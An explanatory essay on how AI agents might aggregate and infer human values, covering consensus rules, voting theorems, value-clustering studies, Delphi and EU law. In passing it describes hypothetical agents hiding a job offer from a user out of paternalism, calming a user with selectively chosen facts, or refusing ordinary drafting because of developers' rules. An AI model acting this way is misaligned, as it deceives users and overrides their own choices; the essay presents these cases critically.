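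### Who can gain by exaggerating

If the fifth resident reports 1.0 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.20, the mean rises to 0.36, and the halfway point rises to 0.55. Under the egalitarian rule, this small lie makes the agent withhold everyone's readings, although four of the five residents would rather share them.

The egalitarian rule is vulnerable to false reports because it uses only the lowest and highest ones. If the resident at 0.1 responded by reporting 0, the two lies would cancel out and the consensus would return to 0.5. The three residents in the middle could report anything between the two extremes without affecting the result. By contrast, three of the five residents would have to report 1.0 to push the median up to 1.0.

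*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) proves a similar result for a related family of rules, which combine reviewers' opinions about how a paper's scores should determine its recommendation. Each rule has two exponents, and only the rule that sets both to 1 meets two basic requirements and is also strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their opinion.

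However, the lie has little effect on the median for the same reason that the fifth resident's honest report has so little. The median depends on whether she is above 0.2 but not on how far above. A developer who wants the consensus to respond to people with unusual priorities has to accept that it will also respond to people who pretend to have them.

Mistakes in estimating people's values have the same effect as lies. If the agent had inferred the 0.9 from a few ambiguous actions, the egalitarian consensus would depend heavily on the estimate most likely to be wrong.

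### What happened with real surveys

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, applied the method to the rankings of 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy survey. The numbers below are positions in the combined ranking, where 1 is the top.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
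|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Infinity | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian consensus is a tie between all five values. In a large group, somebody will probably rank any given value first and somebody else will rank it last, so its consensus position is third, halfway between first and fifth. The largest gap between a participant and the consensus fell from 3 positions to 2, while the average gap rose by up to 8%. The council would learn nothing from a tie, even though the increase in the average gap seems small for a method that includes the minority.

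Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined people's views on which values are relevant to which policies. Only the mean preserved differences in relevance that a council could use. No value was relevant to a given policy for more than half of the participants. The closest was leadership, which 45% connected with the municipality taking charge. With *p* at 1, the consensus was therefore that no value was relevant to any policy. With *p* at infinity, it was that every value was half relevant to every policy.

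In their other case study, the choice of *p* reversed the result. They treated the share of people in each of 34 European countries who consider religion important as that country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness, and weighted each country by its population.

| p | Religiosity | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.479 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.420 |

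Population has no effect at infinity. The figure of 0.580 is halfway between Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22, so including Germany and France does not change it. The comparison is also crude, because someone can be devout and still tolerate divorce. Lera-Leri and colleagues present it as a simplified illustration.

They advise decision-makers to plot the consensus for different values of *p* before choosing one, since the point where the consensus becomes more egalitarian than utilitarian differs between datasets. The plot helps show whether the choice matters. But an official who has seen it can also pick the *p* that gives the answer they wanted, so the council should agree on the principle before anyone calculates the results.

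### When one consensus represents nobody

Suppose there are only four flats, whose residents give privacy weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean and the egalitarian consensus are both 0.5, which is 0.4 away from everybody. With *p* at 1, every number from 0.1 to 0.9 is equally good, because moving towards one pair of residents means moving the same distance away from the other.

A consensus can also fail when people agree on their priorities but not on what the values mean. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives the example of two people who both put security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership and the other, strict gun control. The consensus will still put security first, but the combined meaning of security may match neither person's.

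Lera-Leri and colleagues combine the meanings of values in one step and people's priorities in another, which can produce a decision that everyone opposes. Suppose two neighbours are choosing between a camera and a better lock for their shared entrance. Ana cares only about security and Ben only about privacy. Ana thinks the camera would deter burglars but intrude on people's privacy. Ben thinks it would stop people from reading his post but could help a hacker break in.

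| | Weight on security | Weight on privacy | Camera: security, privacy | Lock: security, privacy | Total for camera | Total for lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | −1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both neighbours want the camera, but an agent that used the averages would buy the lock. Abia and colleagues criticise Lera-Leri and colleagues for not studying the formal properties of their method. They suggest that a method could instead look for the combined values that lead to decisions differing least from those each person's own values would produce. For Ana and Ben, such a method would have to choose the camera.

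### Several groups instead of one

An agent can also divide people into groups with similar priorities and find a consensus within each group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom had made nine choices between two journeys. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were saving time, saving money and comfort. Their program assigns each traveller to the set of weights for these values that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit the travellers assigned to it, and repeats. It also makes occasional random changes to avoid settling too early on a poor grouping.

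A single set of weights matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, two sets matched 81.5%, and three matched 84.5%. These were the three groups, with sizes averaged over ten runs:

| Travellers | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The program did not use people's reasons for travelling, but the groups matched them fairly well. Business trips made up 23% of journeys in the group that put time first and 9% overall. Shopping trips were about twice as common as average in the group that put cost first. These patterns support the grouping, but they also suggest that some of the differences come from the trip rather than the traveller, since the same person may put time first when an employer is paying and cost first at the weekend.

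The improvement from one group to three is small, equivalent to about a third of a choice per traveller. The program always used as many groups as it was allowed, so the researchers had to choose the number themselves, and they chose three although two did better on their own index. The size of the comfort group is also doubtful. The researchers defined comfort as fewer changes and more frequent trains, but when a journey had only one of these advantages, the program could count either journey as more comfortable. This happened in 28% of cases, so the program may have attributed choices to comfort that had little to do with it.

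In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the approach to sequences of actions, using only simulated people. Fifteen simulated firefighters had five different sets of weights between them, and 28 simulated car users had fourteen. The program had them compare sequences of actions, and continued to present new sequences while it learned how to act for each group. On comparisons it had not seen, it matched 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences with four or five groups, and 90.8% of the car users' with four to six. An earlier version that collected no further comparisons matched 91.5% and 77.1%, and the behaviour it learned was very poor. The experiment shows that collecting comparisons throughout learning helps the program, but it did not test this with people who get tired, lie or change their minds.

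The number of groups can instead depend on how far people are willing to compromise. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which each person's agent is given their values and a limit on how much they will concede. Two agents connect only if the difference between their values is within both their limits. Each agent then repeatedly moves its position towards those of its connections, while its owner's original values pull it back, most strongly on the values the owner ranks highest. Connections break when positions get too far apart. The process ends with separate groups, each with its own agreement.

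If everyone in the five flats had a limit of 0.3, the four residents with low weights would agree on about 0.2 and the fifth would keep her 0.9. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the energy survey and on the European countries.

| Limit on concessions | Groups in the energy survey | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 45 | 11 |
| Second lowest | 8 | 2 |
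| Second highest | 3 | 1 |
| Highest | 1 | Not tested |

They consider eight groups the best compromise for the energy survey. One group most wants the region to become a major energy supplier and another ranks that option last, a conflict that a single consensus would hide. Participants' values were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the consensus produced by Lera-Leri and colleagues' method.

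The researchers calculated the limits on concessions from the distances between participants' estimated values. They gave everyone the same limit and did not ask anyone how much they would concede. The groups therefore show which estimates are similar, and the "agreements" are simulated. With the lowest limit, most people ended up in one large group, and many of the other groups had a single member.

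One of the two groups of countries is mainly Eastern European and the other mainly Western. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that the more religious group judges divorce and same-sex parents more favourably. The country figures in the 2024 study by Lera-Leri and colleagues show the opposite. Georgia is strongly negative on both and Denmark is positive, so the two groups' labels were probably swapped.

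Several agreements are most useful when a decision can be divided. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, and a railway can sell both fast tickets and cheap ones. They also mention election campaigns aimed at particular groups, which would use people's values to persuade them rather than serve them. In the five flats, the pump still has to send all the readings or none, so finding two groups describes the conflict more accurately but does not resolve it.

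### What no rule can deliver

A better formula can't remove all of these difficulties. Suppose three residents rank privacy, savings and comfort as follows:

- Maria: privacy, savings, comfort
- Jonas: savings, comfort, privacy
- Ana: comfort, privacy, savings

Two of the three people put privacy above savings, two put savings above comfort, and two put comfort above privacy. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the group has no first priority.

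The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. When there are at least three things to rank, no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of individual rankings:

- it produces a complete and consistent group ranking;
- it puts one thing above another if everybody does;
- it compares any two things using only how people rank those two;
- it doesn't let one person decide everything.

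Averaging people's rankings, as Lera-Leri and colleagues do when *p* is 2, breaks the third condition. Suppose three residents rank cost first, landscape second and leadership third, while two rank landscape first, leadership second and cost third. The average position is 1.6 for landscape and 1.8 for cost, so landscape wins. If the two residents then move leadership to last place, cost's average improves to 1.4 and cost wins, although every resident still ranks cost and landscape in the same order as before.

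The median worked in the five flats because the residents disagreed about only one number. With three values, it can fail. If each of three people gives all their weight to a different value, the median weight of every value is 0, and the group appears to care about nothing. Protection against lying has a similar limit. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that any rule that picks one winner from three or more possible winners, and works for every set of rankings, either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards misreporting.

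### Whether one person's 0.9 equals another's

Arrow's conditions use only the order in which people rank things. Abia and colleagues note that Amartya Sen extended the theory to include the strength of people's preferences and comparisons between people. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) cites John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions of rational choice, a group has to add up its members' utilities with a positive weight for each. But his theorem doesn't determine those weights, and choosing them means deciding how much one person's gain counts against another's loss.

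Making each person's value weights add up to 1 gives everyone the same total to distribute, much like giving each person one vote. This is a reasonable principle of fairness, but it doesn't show that people care equally. Two residents may both give privacy a weight of 0.9 when one is afraid for her life and the other is mildly annoyed.

The weights are also comparable only if the agent scores everyone's options in the same way, as with the driver's two routes. The agent could instead ask each resident how much they would pay to keep the readings private, but a rich resident might offer more than a frightened resident could afford.

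A rule that adds up utilities is very sensitive to how people express the strength of their preferences. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that adding utilities favours minorities with strong opinions, and compares people's intuitions about the sum with those about the Nash product, which multiplies utilities instead. Suppose Maria scores an early heating schedule 2 and a late one 3, while Jonas scores them 4 and 2. The early schedule wins under both rules, with a sum of 6 against 5 and a product of 8 against 6. If Maria multiplies her scores by ten, the late schedule wins by sum, 32 to 24, but the early one still wins by product, 80 to 60.

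The product therefore doesn't require Maria and Jonas to use the same units, but they still have to agree on what counts as zero, for example having no heating at all. Lera-Leri and colleagues' version of utilitarianism is unusual because, unlike the sum, which is sensitive to strong opinions, their rule with *p* at 1 is not affected by how extreme the fifth resident's weight is.

### Asking which value is wiser

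All of these rules take people's priorities as they are. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a method in which people also judge one another's values. A language model first interviews each participant about a particular situation, such as a person asking a chatbot for advice about an abortion. It then writes a value that summarises what the participant thinks matters in that situation. Participants then see pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other in that situation would have become wiser.

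These judgements form a network called a moral graph, in which the values are points and each arrow leads to the value people consider wiser. An algorithm uses the arrows to rank the values, so a value can rank first even if few people started with it. In the five flats, the resident at 0.9 might explain that a violent man could tell from the readings when she was at home. The other four might then agree that protecting a neighbour in danger is wiser than getting faults repaired sooner, though none of them had thought of it before.

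The researchers tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these people as experts beforehand.

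That last result is the most interesting, because a median would have given these women no more influence than anyone else. The approval figures are weaker evidence, because people can accept a fair procedure that reaches a poor answer, though their acceptance does matter for the procedure's legitimacy. The comparisons may also be skewed, because a language model wrote the descriptions that participants compared, and a more attractive description could make a value seem wiser.

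Arrow's problem also applies to the graph. People could judge privacy wiser than savings, savings wiser than comfort, and comfort wiser than privacy, and the algorithm would still have to put one of them first. If the resident at 0.9 kept her reasons to herself so that her neighbours wouldn't learn about the man, the other four would have little reason to judge her value wiser than their own.

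## What inferred values permit an AI agent to do

An agent that knows what someone values, or what a group has agreed on, still needs a reason to act on it. Reasoning that the agent should serve people's values because it works for them can go wrong, as an invented case shows.

Nina is 23 and works in her parents' shop. She asks an agent whether to accept a traineeship as an engineer in another city. At 17, she applied to a university away from home, and her parents refused to speak to her until she withdrew the application. She has turned down two jobs since then, and she says that a good daughter puts her family first. The agent infers that she ranks deference to her family above her career, and it could then reason as follows:

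1. Nina values deferring to her family above her career.
2. An agent should serve the values of the person it works for.
3. So the agent should advise Nina to turn the traineeship down.

Step 1 may be false. Nina may have refused the two jobs because they paid badly, or she may be repeating what her parents expect. An agent that learned about her from casual chats could make the opposite mistake, because the model in *AI and My Values* tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Even if the agent had understood her perfectly, the argument would have two other weaknesses.

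One mistake is to treat a value as a command to obey. On Scheffler's account, Nina values her family if she treats its needs as reasons, which other reasons can outweigh. She could also honour her parents in several ways, for example by taking the traineeship and coming home at weekends, or by helping them hire somebody. Some values don't call for bringing about more of the thing valued. A person who values honesty usually wants to be honest herself, and might refuse to tell one lie even if it stopped two strangers from lying. An agent that tried to increase the total amount of honesty would misunderstand her.

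The other weakness is step 2.

### Why facts about values do not settle what to do

Step 2 is a claim about what an agent ought to do, and no amount of data about Nina could establish it. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) points out that "values" can mean either what people find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles that somebody can defend with reasons. Observing what people find desirable can't by itself justify an ethical principle. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) illustrates this with a deliberately bad argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest.

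A developer can make such an argument formally valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because people often behave badly. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. The developer would also still have to explain why machines ought to imitate us.

Developers often decide how an AI agent ought to act without noticing that they have. One team built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, and Kim and colleagues suggest that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people. The team decided how the wheelchair ought to move when they chose whom it would watch. Kim and colleagues also discuss the Moral Machine, a website that has collected over 30 million answers about whom a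 self-driving car should save in a crash. Its designers made an ethical choice when they left race out of the scenarios, though they could defend it as a way to keep the answers from teaching a car racial prejudice. The omission makes the results less accurate as a description of a culture, and nobody has justified the other preferences they contain.

Kim and colleagues give observed values a smaller role. An ethical principle sets the conditions under which an action is acceptable, and observation helps to establish whether they are met. One of their principles says that people may act on their reasons only if they could still do so when everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose an ambulance driver wants to use the siren on every trip because it saves time. If all ambulance drivers did this, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and using one would no longer save time.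 Researchers can survey drivers to find out whether they would ignore sirens, but they still need the principle to explain why that reaction bears on whether the action is acceptable.

Their principle of autonomy is closer to Nina's case. It forbids interfering with somebody's ethical plan without their informed consent. In their example, a pedestrian steps into the road to catch a bus, and a stranger pulls him back from a car he hasn't noticed. The stranger uses force but doesn't violate the pedestrian's autonomy, because the pedestrian planned to cross only if no car was coming. Similarly, Nina may intend to stay because she thinks the shop would close without her. If the accounts show that it wouldn't, the agent helps her with her own plan by telling her. The agent would interfere with her plan if it hid the job offer because it expected her to refuse.

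This suggests a better version of step 2. Respect for autonomy gives an agent a reason to help people live by their own values, as long as it doesn't violate other principles. However, Kim and colleagues explain their principles only briefly and do not try to defend them in detail. They derive these principles from deontology, a tradition that bases ethics on duties and that many people reject.

### Learning right and wrong from opinions

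Another way to fill the gap is to ask many people what is right. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Delphi classifies "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi's answers matched those of online crowdworkers on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without any training examples. Most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans.

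Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that a machine like Delphi passes a moral judgement when it answers "it's wrong", whatever its developers intended. They also object to averaging people's moral opinions, because the average often just reflects the majority. Francis Galton described a contest in which the average guess came very close to an ox's weight, but a scale could confirm that figure, and moral opinions have no such check. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their opinions could turn those prejudices into verdicts. Societies correct such views through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. Its answer to a new question may also be one that no crowdworker gave.

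Jiang and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that Delphi only describes what people think, just as the World Values Survey reports majority opinions without telling anybody to agree with them. They do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions. They also defend training it on conflicting judgements, pointing out that moral philosophers regularly start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

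They are right about the philosophers, but philosophers resolve a conflict by giving reasons for keeping one intuition and dropping another, which a majority vote doesn't do. The comparison with a survey is weaker, because a survey reports what share of people in a country object to something, while Delphi's answer leaves out who objected and how many disagreed. Delphi was also presented to the public as more than a survey. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, its makers first billed it as a "moral machine" and added a disclaimer within days, as visitors shared offensive answers.

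The researchers' test for prejudice shows why a model like Delphi needs an outside standard. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and counted every denial of a right as an error. Delphi made errors in 1.3% of all cases, but in 6.1% of those about social and economic status, a category that included poor and homeless people. The researchers could count these answers as errors only because they compared them with the declaration instead of the crowdworkers' opinions.

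Jiang and colleagues accept this. They follow John Rawls, who held that ethical theory has to use principles and common judgements to correct each other. The two sides therefore disagree less about ethics than about whether anyone should build a machine that gives moral verdicts.

### Values an agent should hesitate to serve

Nina's agent works from one person's values rather than a majority's, but it faces similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons not to align an agent with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and they adapt their preferences to their circumstances.

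Suppose Nina's father has his own agent, which correctly infers that he values keeping the family together above everything else. He asks it to write a message telling Nina that her mother will fall ill if Nina leaves. His values give the agent a reason to help him run the shop or tell Nina that he will miss her, but however strongly he holds them, they don't give it any authority over her life.

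People can also act on a value they reject, as a smoker acts on a craving he wishes he didn't have. Nina might say she hates still needing her father's permission at 23. Her deference to him would predict her choices very well, but an agent that encouraged it would strengthen a habit she wants to lose.

It is harder to know what to do if Nina endorses her deference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to poverty and the oppression of women, where people may say they are satisfied because they have learned to expect little. Nina may have stopped wanting to be an engineer when it meant losing her parents' company. *Justice After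 Identity* (2026) argues that preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, partly because people adapt them to oppressive conditions.

If satisfying preferences were the final standard, Nina's parents would have done nothing wrong, because they changed what she wanted and then gave her what she now wanted.

But discounting every value that began with pressure would be a mistake. Parents also pressure children into telling the truth, and many adults are grateful for it. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) proposes a narrower test. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. Khader also warns against assuming that people with such preferences can't choose for themselves, because some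 are making the best bargain available. Nina may be giving way to her parents because she expects to inherit the shop. What happened when she was 17 gives the agent reason to ask about her deference, but not enough reason to dismiss it.

### What could replace step 2

One replacement is to serve the values Nina would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In the strongest version of this idea, her own judgement remains the authority, and the agent corrects only for mistakes and pressures she would want corrected. This explains why following a misinformed wish doesn't serve the person who has it, and it also works well for disowned values. The agent would ask what Nina would choose if she knew that her parents would keep speaking to her.

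The agent can't observe this better-informed Nina, so it has to decide what she would be like. She might want to be an engineer if she had never been through her parents' silence, or prefer the shop if she had already spent a lonely year in the other city. Each version knows something the real Nina doesn't, and choosing between them requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an agent can't learn from behaviour.

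In a more modest version, Nina does the reflecting herself. The agent tells her what it has inferred, describes the traineeship accurately and asks whether she still ranks her family first after considering how she came to do so. Her answer is better evidence than the agent's guess about an ideal Nina, although the conversation may change her ranking.

Gabriel favours looking for principles that people with different reasonable beliefs could all accept as fair, without first settling which moral theory is true. He considers human rights that many cultures already recognize, principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and democratic procedures. If people wrote rules for career agents without knowing whether they would be the daughter, the parent or the employer, they would probably want the agent to give accurate information, keep a user's questions from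 her relatives, and refuse to help one family member threaten another. They would be much less likely to agree on how much an adult owes her parents, so the rules would leave that to Nina. Fair principles therefore limit what the agent may do but determine little of its advice.

Even fair rules can impose other people's values on a user. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that refuses to gender an email draft because its developers' rules forbid it. The paper argues that such rules could in principle be coercive, and that whoever is behind them would then be responsible for the coercion. Whether they are coercive depends partly on background conditions. For example, the user would have less to complain about if they could easily switch to another agent.

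*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that an agent should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those norms. We already judge human advisers in a similar way. A good careers adviser would describe the traineeship accurately, ask what Nina's family depends on her for, and find out whether she could start later. The adviser would keep what she said confidential and leave the choice to her. The adviser could do all this without deciding whether her deference is authentic. Giving relevant advice requires knowing her values, but the role limits what the adviser may do with that knowledge.

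The norms of a role can also be unjust. Careers advisers used to steer girls towards nursing and secretarial work, and many thought this was good advice. The people who write the norms may have different priorities from the people the agent serves. *AI and My Values* cites a survey by Jakesch and colleagues in which the general public put safety, privacy and performance first, while AI practitioners emphasized fairness more and rated such values less important overall.

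For Nina's question, the norms of a good adviser give the most usable answer, with fair principles as a check on them. Neither would let the agent choose for her. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes limiting someone's options for their own good as unjustified paternalism when, among other cases, the helper has misjudged the person's values, the person is acting on informed and considered values, or the helper could have given the person the information they needed to choose for themselves. The last condition nearly always applies to career advice. An agent would fail this test if it left the traineeship out of Nina's search results because it predicted she would refuse, or if it hid jobs near the shop to free her from her family.

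What an agent may do based on an inferred value also depends on how easily Nina can undo it. The agent can use a fairly uncertain inference to choose which question to ask or which fact to mention first, because she can ignore both. But it should have her explicit agreement before it turns down the employer.

### Permission to infer

The agent needs Nina's permission to build a picture of her values before it asks her anything. Liscio and colleagues argue that value inference is legitimate only if people consent to it and have explicit channels to dispute the results. They also think value inference could support a broader idea of consent, taken from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in which an action should fit the person's values as well as have their permission.

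Inferred values would protect people if an agent had to consider them in addition to getting permission. If Nina clicks "agree" to share her profile with employers, an agent that knows she values privacy should check that she meant to. Using inferred values in place of permission would be dangerous, because a company could then use Nina's profile to infer that she would have consented to being profiled. Liscio and colleagues do not propose this, but they call modelling consent and dissent on a computer an open challenge, and developers may be tempted to infer consent instead of asking for it.

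Pressure can shape consent just as it shapes values. If Nina's father pays for the agent and can open her profile, she may agree to whatever it asks without revealing anything. The agent should ask about each source of evidence separately and let her answer in private, so that she can let it read her CV but not her messages to her mother. Those messages also contain evidence of her mother's values, and her mother hasn't agreed to let the agent read them.

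To use a channel for dissent, Nina needs the kind of explanation that would let Amber correct her profile. Nina should also be able to delete her profile, or refuse one without losing the service. Talat and colleagues defend a right to contest moral judgements because ethical views develop through debate and disagreement. Nina may therefore object to her scores, to the list of values, or to profiling itself, and she needs to reach a person who can change the system.

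Liscio and colleagues connect legitimacy with people's belief that the procedure is fair. That belief matters, but people can trust an unfair procedure, especially if they have learned to expect little.

### The privacy cost of a value profile

Language models can infer a lot about people from text they wrote for other purposes. *AI and My Values* cites research by Robin Staab and colleagues, who found that models infer sensitive personal attributes almost as well as people do, at a fraction of the cost. In their 2023 experiment, GPT-4 read comments by 520 Reddit users and guessed attributes such as location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. The answers counted as correct came from people who had read the comments, not from the users, so the figure measures agreement with a careful human reader. Current models may well do better.

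Values seem harder to infer than facts like these, since the predictions in *AI and My Values* matched people's questionnaire answers only moderately well. But an inaccurate profile can harm someone too. An employer that obtained a record saying Nina puts her family before her career might decide not to interview her, even if the record was wrong. An accurate profile would also make her easier to manipulate, a danger that *AI and My Values* calls "weaponized empathy".

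An agent can reduce these risks by storing less. To search for jobs for Nina, it needs to take into account that she wants to be able to get home at weekends, but it doesn't need a permanent record that she defers to her father or of what happened when she was 17.

### What European law covers

Two European Union laws deal directly with parts of this problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024 bans certain uses of AI.

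| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Using data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies | Values that are not clearly beliefs of these kinds, such as ambition |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Advice that a person considers and then follows |
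| AI Act, Article 5, on manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a decision and cause significant harm, or are likely to | Accurate but selective information, and minor harms |
| AI Act, Article 5, on biometric data | Using data such as facial images to infer an individual's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs | The same inferences from text, purchases or questionnaires |

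In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveals sensitive information only indirectly. An agent that worked out Nina's religion from her shopping would therefore need an exception. It is less clear whether ranking family above career counts as a philosophical belief. In 2009 a British employment appeal tribunal decided that a belief in man-made climate change, and in the duties that follow from it, could count as one, though it was applying a law against workplace discrimination. If courts interpreted the GDPR the same way, a household that put sustainability first might have more protection than one that put saving money first, even if an agent had inferred both rankings from the same kind of purchase.

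Other values are still personal data, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting somebody's preferences and behaviour. People can ask to see such data and can sometimes object to its use. But outside Article 9, a company can rely on its own legitimate interests instead of consent if the person's interests and rights don't override them. Liscio and colleagues make consent a condition of value inference, which is stricter than the law.

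If an employer's software rejected Nina without any human involvement, Article 22 would probably apply and she could contest the decision. But if she rejects the employer because of her agent's advice, the decision is formally her own, so she can't contest it under Article 22.

The ban on manipulation would probably not cover the agent that calmed Jonas with true but selected facts about gas leaks, since having a gas boiler is hardly a significant harm. The AI Act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It is unclear whether pressure from parents would count. The ban on biometric inference has even less effect here, because researchers mostly infer values from choices, questionnaires, text and conversation.

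None of these rules replaces step 2. An agent that had Nina's explicit consent and an accurate profile of her could openly tell her to stay in the shop because she values obedience, probably without breaking any of the rules.
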